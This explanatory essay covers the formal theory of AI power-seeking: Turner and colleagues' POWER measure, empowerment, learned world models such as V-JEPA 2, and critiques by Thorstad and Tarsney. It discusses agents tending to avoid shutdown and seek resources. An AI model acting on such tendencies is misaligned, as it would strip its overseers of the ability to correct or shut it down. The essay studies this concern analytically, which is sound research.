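# Power-seeking in a learned world model and in the real environment

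## Planners, learned world models and the real environment

Power-seeking, in the theory of artificial agents, means choosing actions that lead to situations from which an agent could achieve many different goals. Money is an everyday example of power, since it helps with most things a person might want. A physically restrained person has little power because they can achieve few goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines this idea mathematically. Its definitions assume a complete list of the situations an agent can be in and an exact rule for how its actions lead from one to another.

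Many planning systems choose actions with a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment changes in response to the agent's actions. The environment is the real system in which those actions take effect, though in an experiment it may itself be a simulator. A world model can omit some situations, treat different ones as the same, or predict changes that cannot happen in the environment. An agent's power in the model, which depends on the model's states and transitions, may therefore differ from its power in the environment, which depends on the real ones.

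### States, actions and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual description of a decision problem that unfolds over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) lists five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

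Suppose a robot is at a junction in a building. It can enter a dock, where it switches off permanently, or a hall that leads to three rooms.

| From | The robot can go to |
|---|---|
| Junction | Dock or hall |
| Hall | Room A, room B or room C |
| Dock | Nowhere else (it stays, switched off) |
| Any of the three rooms | Nowhere else (it stays in that room) |

The robot cannot stay at the junction or in the hall, and every move succeeds. There are six states, four of them terminal. Turner and colleagues call a state terminal if every action there leads back to it. The dock is a state like the others, even though the robot is off there, and a reward function can assign it the highest reward of any state.

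A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Enter the hall, then room B" is a policy for the robot. Its value from a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect when it starts there and follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

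Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, at a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. He also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step, so a value close to 1 describes an agent with a long future. An optimal policy has the highest value available. The designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm finds the policy.

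All this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A real robot usually has a camera image instead, and Murphy points out that a picture of a door could come from many places in a building, each of which might require a different action.

### How a system learns a world model

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of more than 400 works, uses separate notation for the environment and the learned model. The environment has a hidden state $x$ and a true transition rule $T(x' \mid x, a)$. The model has a latent state $z$, its internal encoding of a situation, and a learned rule $p_\theta(z' \mid z, a)$. The planner, the reward and the discount rate all use the model's predictions but are not part of the model. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome scores best, and however long it runs, it searches only among latent states.

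Training starts from recorded transitions, each consisting of what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) collected 10,000 runs of a car-racing game from an agent that acted at random. They trained two neural networks on these runs without using any reward. One learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. The other learned to predict a probability distribution over the next list, given the current one, the action and a memory of earlier frames.

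*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies a similar method to real footage. Its action-conditioned model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely, with no labels for the task or for success. An encoder already trained on internet video turned each frame into a latent state. A new predictor with about 300 million parameters learned to predict the next frame's latent state from the frames and arm movements so far.

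Murphy notes that training a world model without rewards is practical because the same model can later be used with any reward function. Measures of power also range over many reward functions, so such a model provides most of what a power calculation needs. However, its transitions may be wrong. Murphy warns in particular that a policy may query the model about states missing from the collected data, where its predictions can be unreliable.

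### Three uses of the model

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning from background planning. Decision-time planning uses the model to improve the agent's current choice, for example by searching action sequences or by tree search. Background planning uses the model to improve the agent while it is not interacting with the environment, for example by training a policy on imagined experience.

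**Searching action sequences.** The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the best-scoring few, refits the distribution to them and repeats. The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) runs 30 rounds of 50 sequences each and looks 5 to 25 steps ahead, depending on the task. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a system for robotic manipulation, the search starts from a distribution fitted to actions inferred from the training data, so the first candidates resemble movements the model was trained on.

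A planner that fixes its sequence of actions in advance takes no account of what the agent will find out on the way. This matters for power, because such a planner undervalues a state whose merit lies in the choice it leaves open. In an example from Murphy, moving down earns 20 for certain. Moving up leads with equal probability to one of two states. In each state, one further move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, but the good move differs between the two. Every fixed plan that begins with "up" averages 15, so the planner moves down. An agent that could pick its second move after seeing which state it had reached would go up and earn 30 every time. Planning again after the first move doesn't help, because the planner has already gone down.

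In **tree search**, the planner builds a tree of possible futures, with a branch for each action. An exhaustive search takes time proportional to $(|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|)^d$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d$ is the depth, so it is infeasible for large problems. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples parts of the tree. It follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new state at the edge, estimates that state's value and uses the estimate to update the values of the actions that led there.

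AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, was given the rules of each game to use in its search. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searches with a learned model instead. MuZero is trained to predict reward, value and good actions accurately, but not to reproduce the board or screen. According to the paper, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Such a model can be very useful for winning while poorly representing what the environment allows.

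**Training a policy on imagined experience.** Searching afresh at every step is slow. The alternative is to generate artificial experience with the model and train a policy on it, so that acting later takes no search at all. Dyna, an early method of this type, mixes imagined transitions with real ones. Ha and Schmidhuber went further in a second experiment, based on the video game Doom, where the agent must dodge fireballs. They had the model predict whether the agent would die as well as what it would observe next, trained the policy entirely inside the generated game, and then moved it to the actual one. (They also found that a policy can profit from the model's mistakes.)

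### One decision from start to finish

The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* shows how a planner, a learned world model and the real environment interact. An operator gives the system a picture of the goal, such as the gripper at a particular spot above the table.

1. **Encoding.** The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal picture into latent states, each a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at every position.
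2. **Prediction.** For each candidate action the predictor computes the latent state that should follow. An action is a small change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The planner considers only displacements of up to about 13 cm, because larger ones are relatively rare in the training data.
3. **Scoring.** The score is the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's, and smaller is better. CEM refines the candidates over 10 rounds, with 800 samples per round, in about 16 seconds per action.
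4. **Execution.** The arm carries out the best action.
5. **Replanning.** The camera supplies a new frame and the procedure starts again.

The score is a distance between encodings, so it measures success only indirectly. In one test the researchers varied a single action and plotted the score. The true displacement to the goal was 0.1 along one axis, but the best score came at about 0.05. They reasonably took this as evidence that the model predicted the effects of actions fairly well. The direction was right, and replanning made up much of the shortfall. In the reaching tasks they plotted, the gripper got closer to its target with each step and ended less than 4 cm away.

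Systems differ in how much they execute before observing the environment again. V-JEPA 2-AC executes one action, and *DexLatentWorld* executes the first part of its plan. The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) executes the optimised sequence before it plans again, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or its interaction limit. Frequent observation limits the damage from a wrong prediction if the agent can still change course, which the robot at the junction cannot do after one step into the dock.

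The arm's behaviour is not evidence of power-seeking. In the timed comparison, the planner looked one step ahead and scored actions only by distance to a goal image, so it could not favour an action for the options it would open later. A longer horizon would make this possible, but *V-JEPA 2* reports that accuracy falls as the model makes more successive predictions from its own earlier ones. The options that matter most for power are often several steps away, where the model is less reliable.

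### Three questions about power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version of the instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Many kinds of intelligent agent are therefore likely to pursue those aims.

Acquiring resources and resisting deactivation are the standard candidates for power-seeking behavior. Turner and colleagues study power-seeking by optimal policies in a given Markov decision process (MDP). Their measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so an agent that enters a hall only to reach room B still gains whatever power comes with being in the hall. Turner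 and colleagues leave the extension from optimal policies to learned ones to future work.

With a learned world model in between, "does the agent seek power?" splits into three questions.

- **Does the planner prefer the action that gains power in its model?** The answer depends on the latent states, the learned transitions, the score and the search method. Someone with a copy of the system could settle it without ever running the robot.
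- **Does that power exist in the environment?** This is a fact about the real transitions, and it holds whether or not any model represents them.
- **Does executing the plan obtain it?** The power may be real and the planner may aim for it, and the attempt can still fail. V-JEPA 2-AC reached its target position in every trial, yet across two laboratories it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, though both objects were there to be grasped.

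Leaving aside the case where there is no power to gain on either side, the answers can combine in three ways.

| Where the power exists | What the planner can do with it | What execution can bring |
|---|---|---|
| In both the model and the environment | Find it and aim for it | Real power, if the plan works |
| In the model only | Find it and aim for it | None of the predicted power |
| In the environment only | Nothing deliberate, since its predictions omit it | Real power, but only by accident |

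The middle row depends on model-only options, which are outcomes that the model predicts the agent can reach but the environment does not allow. Choosing a plan because such an error makes it look better is called model exploitation, and the plan then does worse in the environment than in the model. The bottom row depends on unmodelled options, which are outcomes the agent can reach but its model does not represent. An agent may reach these by accident while pursuing something else, and anyone who examined only its predictions would have had no warning.

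Real cases will seldom fit neatly into one row. Power comes in degrees, and a model may represent most of a state's options correctly while including one that doesn't exist and omitting one that does. A state can then have power in both the model and the environment, but more in one than in the other. Which of two states has more power can also differ between the model and the environment.

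## How power is defined over a set of states

Comparing a state's power in a model with its power in the environment requires a number for each. Turner and colleagues define such a number, POWER, based on the options available from a state.

### From visits to POWER

A starting state and a policy together determine how often the agent will be in each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution:

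$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with one entry per state, which is 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and 0 for every other state. The sum therefore counts the visits to each state, giving later visits less weight. Suppose the robot starts in the hall, goes to room B and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its visit distribution has 1 for the hall, 9 for room B (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on) and 0 for the other four states.

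The hall has three visit distributions, one for each room. The dock has only one, with 10 visits to the dock. The set of all visit distributions from a state, written $\mathcal{F}(s)$, formally represents the agent's options there. Rewards in this theory belong to states, so a reward function is also a list with one entry per state, $\mathbf{r}$. Multiplying a policy's visit distribution by $\mathbf{r}$ entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's value. The optimal value is the highest value from any visit distribution in $\mathcal{F}(s)$.

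The average optimal value extends this from one reward function to a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r}\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \mathbf{f}(\gamma)^\top \mathbf{r}\right]$$

The maximum is inside the average, so the agent takes the best option for each reward function drawn. An extra option can therefore raise power but never lower it.

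As a measure of power this still has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the present state's reward. The factor in front rescales the weights of later steps to add up to 1. POWER is then the weighted average reward per step, from the next step onward, that an agent could expect by perfectly pursuing a goal drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$.

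### The robot's POWER

Let the reward of each state be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A robot in the dock has no choice, so its POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. A robot in the hall can pick the best of three rooms. The probability that $n$ draws all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the mean of the largest is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| State | POWER |
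|---|---|
| Dock | 1/2 |
| Hall with one room | 1/2 |
| Hall with two rooms | 2/3 |
| Hall with three rooms | 3/4 |
| Hall with nine rooms | 9/10 |

The gain from each extra room shrinks quickly, and a tenth room would add less than 0.01. The dock's value of 1/2 is what an agent gets on average when it has no choice, so it doesn't mean that the robot has some control left there. Only the differences between states matter.

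The junction's POWER depends on the discount rate. It is close to 2/3 when $\gamma$ is near 0, because only the next state counts and the robot can choose between two. It is close to 4/5 when $\gamma$ is near 1, because the robot effectively picks the best of four terminal states. A far-sighted robot therefore loses POWER whichever way it goes. Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as relative for this sort of reason. For the far-sighted robot, entering the hall seeks more POWER than entering the dock, even though both moves reduce its POWER.

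For an agent that maximises average reward over an endless future, the rewards it passes on the way don't matter, so the hall is optimal whenever the best of the four terminal states is a room. This happens in 3/4 of draws. The hall's POWER is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence of the uniform distribution. If the rewards were drawn from a bell curve instead, the hall's POWER would change, but the chance that the hall is optimal would still be 3/4. An agent with $\gamma$ near 0 compares the hall's own reward with the dock's, so for that agent the chance is only 1/2.

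### What "most reward functions" means

Everything so far depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the distribution always places the only reward in the dock, the dock has more POWER than the hall. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by comparing each reward function with versions that assign the same rewards to different states.

If a reward function makes the dock the best terminal state, swapping the rewards of the dock and room A makes room A the best, so the hall is optimal. Swapping the dock's reward with that of room B or room C has the same effect. If the six states have six different rewards, there are 720 ways to assign them. The dock is the best terminal state in 180 of these, and a room is the best in the other 540. The full set of rearrangements is the reward function's orbit, and a distribution over reward functions has an orbit too.

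A claim such as "the hall has at least as much POWER as the dock" is defined to hold for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give the hall more POWER as give the dock more. Equal numbers are enough, although the theorems add conditions under which the reverse claim fails. The definition counts every rearrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice.

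The swap works only if one action's options contain a relabelled copy of the other's. At an arbitrary discount rate this condition is strict, because a single exchange of states must match the visit distributions at every step. The two actions must also lead to regions that the agent cannot enter in any other way. The robot's building does not meet these conditions, because the dock is one step from the junction and the rooms are two. It would meet them with a corridor in front of the dock, since the corridor could be exchanged with the hall and the dock with room A. Entering the hall would then be optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate.

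The condition is looser for average reward, because only long-run outcomes count, meaning the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state. Under the theorem, policies that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger of two sets of these outcomes if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set and neither set involves a state that appears in any other relevant long-run outcome. The original building meets this condition. The video game Pac-Man also meets it if being caught by a ghost leads to a terminal "game over" state, because the player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by staying alive. Most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, though few of them resemble the game's score.

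The claim about "most" can fail when these symmetry conditions don't hold. Suppose the doors in the hall are unreliable, so that the robot ends up in the room it chose 90% of the time and in each of the others 5% of the time. With independent uniform rewards, little changes, and the hall is still optimal in about 71% of draws. But now take a reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other five. If the 0 falls on any of the three rooms, the dock earns 1 for certain and the hall at most 0.95. The hall does better only if the 0 falls on the dock. If the 0 falls on the junction or the hall, the two options are equal. Switching off is better in three arrangements and worse in one, so the claim about "most" is false here. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and this example does not satisfy it.

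### POWER is the analyst's measure

A move to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the move to the state with less POWER is optimal in two-thirds of draws.

Closing the dock in the robot's building and adding a side door from the junction to a lobby next to rooms A and B shows how this can happen. The hall opens directly onto room C and reaches A and B only through a long passage. If only the rooms carry reward and $\gamma$ is close to 1, so that delay reduces value only slightly, the hall's POWER is close to 3/4 and the lobby's is close to 2/3. But the robot needs the hall only if C is its best room, which is true for about one in three draws of the reward function. In the other draws, the best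 room is A or B, and the robot gets there sooner through the lobby than through the higher-POWER hall. POWER averages how much each reward function can yield, whereas an action's chance of being optimal depends on how many reward functions it is best for.

An ordinary planner computes none of this. It has one reward function, or in V-JEPA 2-AC's case one goal picture, and it looks for the actions that score best. A robot sent to room B enters the hall because room B is beyond it, and it would do the same if someone bricked up the other two rooms. The average over reward functions belongs to an analyst who knows the building, does not know the goal and wants to predict where the robot will go. In the original building, with independent rewards and a far-sighted robot, that analyst should bet on the hall at three to one. Once the analyst learns the goal, the planner's one reward function settles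 the matter and POWER has nothing to add. (An agent can also compute a measure of power and act on it. Power is then part of its objective.)

### Agents that are not optimal

A planner that samples a few hundred action sequences will often miss the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$.

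One example is a Pac-Man game that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A fruit is the best ending in four of them and death in two, a ratio of two to one. Counting the same way for the robot's three rooms gives a ratio of three to one, whereas the earlier theorem gave only "at least as many".

Many procedures pass the test, including one that tries several actions, estimates the reward of each and picks the one that looks best. A procedure fails if it always makes the same choice, whatever its parameter, or if it lacks the necessary skill. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward function can retarget it to the rooms beyond. An algorithm able to explore three more rooms can collect a key in the first room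 or leave to find a sword. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. They speculate that more capable algorithms, including planners, are generally more retargetable. The same reasoning suggests that a planner can't be retargeted to the other rooms if its model contains no way out of the first, however good its search.

Turner and colleagues also sketch a version of POWER for agents with incomplete knowledge, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. In their example, the agent can go left, where two terminal states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$, and the agent has never found either action. Going left therefore gives this agent more POWER, although going right would give a fully informed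 agent more. The agent's POWER at the start rises as its knowledge grows. With uniform rewards, it rises from 1/2 when the agent acts at random to 3/4 when it can choose among three terminal states, and to 5/6 when it can choose among all five.

This is the closest the theory comes to power under a faulty model, and it covers only the case where the agent misses options it has, which then drop out of the total. Options that the agent only imagines add nothing to the total, because the environment's true transitions still determine where each known policy leads.

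### Empowerment

An older measure does without reward functions altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings and also perceive that influence. They treat the link from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel. Empowerment in state $r$ is the capacity of that channel:

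$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S; A \mid r)$$

$A$ is the action, or a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S$ is the sensor reading that follows. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. The maximum is over all probability distributions of actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

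With reliable doors and one step to go, the robot's empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in the hall and 0 in the dock. POWER also ranks the hall above the dock. If rooms A and B look identical to the robot's camera, its only sensor, the robot can produce only two distinguishable readings from the hall, and its empowerment there falls to 1 bit. Its POWER remains 3/4, because POWER is calculated for an agent that always knows which state it is in, with a separate reward for each room.

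The measures also treat time differently. Empowerment must be calculated over a fixed number of steps. The junction has 1 bit of empowerment over one step and 2 bits over two, if all four terminal states are distinguishable. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of how many steps to use is arbitrary, and they give an example in which empowerment alternates between odd and even horizons and never converges. They also object that empowerment counts only control over the final reading and ignores what the agent could control along the way, although they accept that a version defined over whole trajectories might fix this.

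Both measures take the states and transitions as given, and for a planner with a learned model, this matters more than their differences. POWER needs $\mathcal{F}(s)$, which comes from the transition function, and empowerment needs the probability of each reading after each action. Either measure can be computed from a learned model's transitions, and the result is a valid number for power in the model. If the model adds a fourth, non-existent room to the hall, POWER is 4/5 and empowerment is 2 bits. If it merges rooms A and B, POWER is 2/3 and empowerment is 1 bit. No one could tell from either calculation that the building has three rooms. Salge and colleagues note that an agent computes only an approximation of its own empowerment, which the quality of its world model can skew.

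### Limits and objections

Turner and colleagues restrict their theorems to finite decision processes in which the agent observes the state and acts optimally. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but state that the results do not prove superintelligent systems would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli remove the restriction to optimal agents, but they do not see how to apply their result to decision processes with infinitely many states and partial observation, the kind a robot arm with a camera faces.

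In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks what the theorems contribute to the case that AI could be catastrophic. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can have POWER as the theorems define it while wanting only to benefit humanity or save the whales.

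I think few defenders of the theorems need to resist this.

Turner and colleagues present the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at others' expense as a conjecture, and say they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial answer. He argues that power need not be competitive, since friends who would all defer to one another about pizza toppings each have complete power over the order. But where agents want different things and won't defer, one can have its way only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Thorstad's point still applies to anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophe.

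Thorstad next objects to counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In the robot's building, the dock would contain nine states in which the robot counts sheep, and it could stay in any of them. There would then be twelve possible terminal outcomes, so the hall would be optimal in only a quarter of draws. If this prediction is right, Thorstad argues, designers can remove the danger by adding Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep states alike, he argues, then counting states was never a good guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

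The best reply is to count only differences that a goal could plausibly depend on. In part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli rearrange the values of four kinds of item, but not of individual screens. If no plausible goal distinguishes one sheep from another, the nine states count as one and the hall is back at 3/4. This rescues the argument, but it requires a substantive assumption about which differences matter to goals. With a learned world model, the encoder partly determines which differences count, because it merges some situations and splits others.

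Thorstad also argues that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goals it has, so what it would do with rearranged goals is irrelevant unless it could easily have had them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse assignment is mathematically possible, but his upbringing was never likely to produce it. Listing more crimes he might commit increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

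Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer. They consider only goals consistent with the rewards that the agent received in training, rather than every shuffled goal, and assume that it learns one of these. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown. The argument is convincing to the extent that training leaves open which of these goals the agent learns, but Thorstad expects a capable learner with reasonable data to narrow the choice further.

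Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents tend to seek power, but he shows that power cannot rank every pair of options. He works with finite decision trees and utilities over final outcomes, and measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. His "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome, rules out no function and gives complete indifference zero probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1, and will accept some risk to get it.

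Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, so neither set contains the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can triple the weight of one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

| Agent's utilities | Strike out one outcome | Triple the weight of one |
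|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent and uniform, on average | 3/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the position that better protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the position with a better chance of the one good outcome. The unreliable doors split agents the same way, with the dock as the safe choice. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on how its utilities are distributed. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions predicts the likelier choice under every distribution that meets his conditions. POWER gives every state a number, but only after the analyst has fixed a distribution. With independent uniform rewards, it rates these two positions equally.

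Tarsney himself gives the best argument that the ranking can still help predict what an agent will do. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in a position at least as good as any other, whatever its utilities, and a position close to that one is nearly as attractive. The gaps in the ranking therefore matter less for an agent with a real chance of near-total control, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. He concludes that the general tendency to seek power may be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do when it is among many others of comparable strength and gaining power is risky and closes off other things worth having.

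## How a learned representation changes what counts as an option

Someone who knew the robot's building defined its six states, whereas in a learned world model the encoder determines the latent states. The hall can therefore have different POWER under two encoders, even if both models always predict their own latent states correctly.

### Merging the rooms and splitting the dock

Suppose rooms A, B and C look alike to the robot's camera, and the encoder gives all three the same latent state. The model correctly predicts that every door in the hall leads to that state. But in the model, the hall leads to only one terminal state, so its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The dock's POWER is also 1/2, so by this measure the robot has no more power in the hall than when it is switched off in the dock.

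An encoder can also split one state into several. Suppose it registers whether the robot faces north, east or west when it switches off at the dock. If the robot can choose its direction at the dock's entrance, it has three terminal states to choose from, and POWER at the entrance rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the same as in the hall. The extra states add no choice if chance determines which one follows. For example, an encoder might register whether the dock's indicator lamp is red, amber or green. If the colour is random, the robot can expect a weighted average of three draws, and the mean of that average is 1/2 however likely each colour is. Empowerment at the dock's entrance, calculated over latent states, is likewise higher when the robot has a choice. It is 1.58 bits if the robot chooses the direction and 0 if chance determines the colour.

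The table assumes that each latent state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The last column gives the share of draws in which a robot that maximises average reward does best by entering the hall.

| Encoding | POWER in the hall | POWER at the dock's entrance | Hall is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent state per real state | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rooms A and B merged | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
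| All three rooms merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dock split in three, robot chooses | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Dock split in three, equal chances | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Rooms merged, dock split, robot chooses | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The building is the same and the model is perfectly accurate in every row, but the odds on the hall range from five to one in favour to three to one against.

The row with equal chances is slightly odd, because the split changes neither POWER and still makes the hall more attractive. An average of three draws is seldom very high, so the dock is less often the best thing on offer. (If the dock is worth $m$, the best room beats it with probability $1 - m^3$, and the mean of $m^3$ is 1/6 when $m$ is the average of three uniform draws.)

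Splitting everything evenly instead narrows the differences in POWER. Suppose the encoder distinguishes 100 final positions in each room and 100 in the dock, and the robot can choose among them. The hall's POWER is then 300/301 and the dock entrance's is 100/101. The gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to less than 0.01, although the hall is still optimal in 3/4 of draws. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the expected value of the highest reward across all states. With $n$ states and independent uniform rewards, this limit is $n/(n+1)$, so if an encoder produces very many latent states, every state with real choices can have POWER close to 1. The encoder in V-JEPA 2 turns each frame into 360,448 numbers, so two frames will almost never share a latent state. Computing POWER from such a model would first require grouping its latent states, and the result would depend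 on the grouping as well as on the robot's surroundings.

An encoder can merge different states and still have low prediction error if the error is measured as a distance between latent states. For example, an encoder that gave every camera frame the same latent state would make the next latent state perfectly predictable. Every state would then have a POWER of 1/2.

The building still has three rooms after the merge, so the hall's POWER in the environment is still 3/4, but a planner restricted to the merged model can't obtain that much on average. If room B is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the model gives all three doors the same score, and the robot picks one for reasons unrelated to the goal. On average it gets the mean of the three rooms' rewards, which comes to 1/2 over many draws of the rewards. So the figure of 1/2 correctly describes what this planner can obtain from the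 hall, though a planner with a finer encoder could obtain 3/4.

### Which goals a latent count covers

Merging also changes what "most reward functions" means. Write $\phi(x)$ for the latent state that the encoder assigns to the real state $x$. A reward function $r$ over latent states corresponds to this reward function over the building:

$$R(x) = r(\phi(x))$$

Any two real states with the same latent state get the same reward, so permuting rewards over latent states covers only goals that treat merged states alike. After the three rooms merge, the building has four latent states, and there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to them. All 24 reward the three rooms equally, which none of the 720 ways to assign six different rewards to the six real states does. The two versions of "most" therefore cover sets of goals that don't overlap, so they can disagree. The rooms beat the dock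 in 12 of the 24 cases, but the best room beats it in 540 of the 720.

Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as voting on which state has more POWER, with one vote each. If an encoder merges the rooms, goals that distinguish between them are no longer counted. If it splits the dock by direction, it adds goals that depend on which way a switched-off robot is facing. Dreamland, the network of harmless states in the objection to counting, had the same effect on the vote, but it required new states in the environment, whereas an encoder can reverse the odds without changing the building.

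A learned representation can affect how widely the theorems apply. Turner and colleagues expect their result about average reward to cover many environments, partly because real spaces are regular. If a robot can move reliably among three similar rooms, its position is a room number and a place within that room, so the long-run outcomes fall into three matching sets. An encoder that keeps the place but omits the room number turns those three sets into one. In the robot's building, the theorem still holds after the encoder merges the rooms, but it now holds in both directions, so it gives the hall no advantage over the dock.

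### What a single task needs from a model

A designer who wants the robot to do one job may have good reason to merge states. Exact bisimulation is the strict test of when merging is harmless. It sorts states into groups such that any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same group have the same reward and, for every action $a$, the same probability of moving into each group $C$:

$$R(s) = R(t), \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} T(s' \mid t, a)$$

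Suppose the robot earns 0.8 per step in each room, 0.2 at the dock, and nothing at the junction or in the hall. The three rooms have equal rewards and the robot stays in whichever one it enters, so they pass the test and can share a latent state. The dock can't join them because its reward differs. At the junction, the choice is between 0.2 immediately at the dock and 0.8 later through the hall. The hall is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/4, both in the merged model and in a model with all six states. The merger therefore preserves the best action and the value of every state, but it reduces the hall's POWER to that of the dock.

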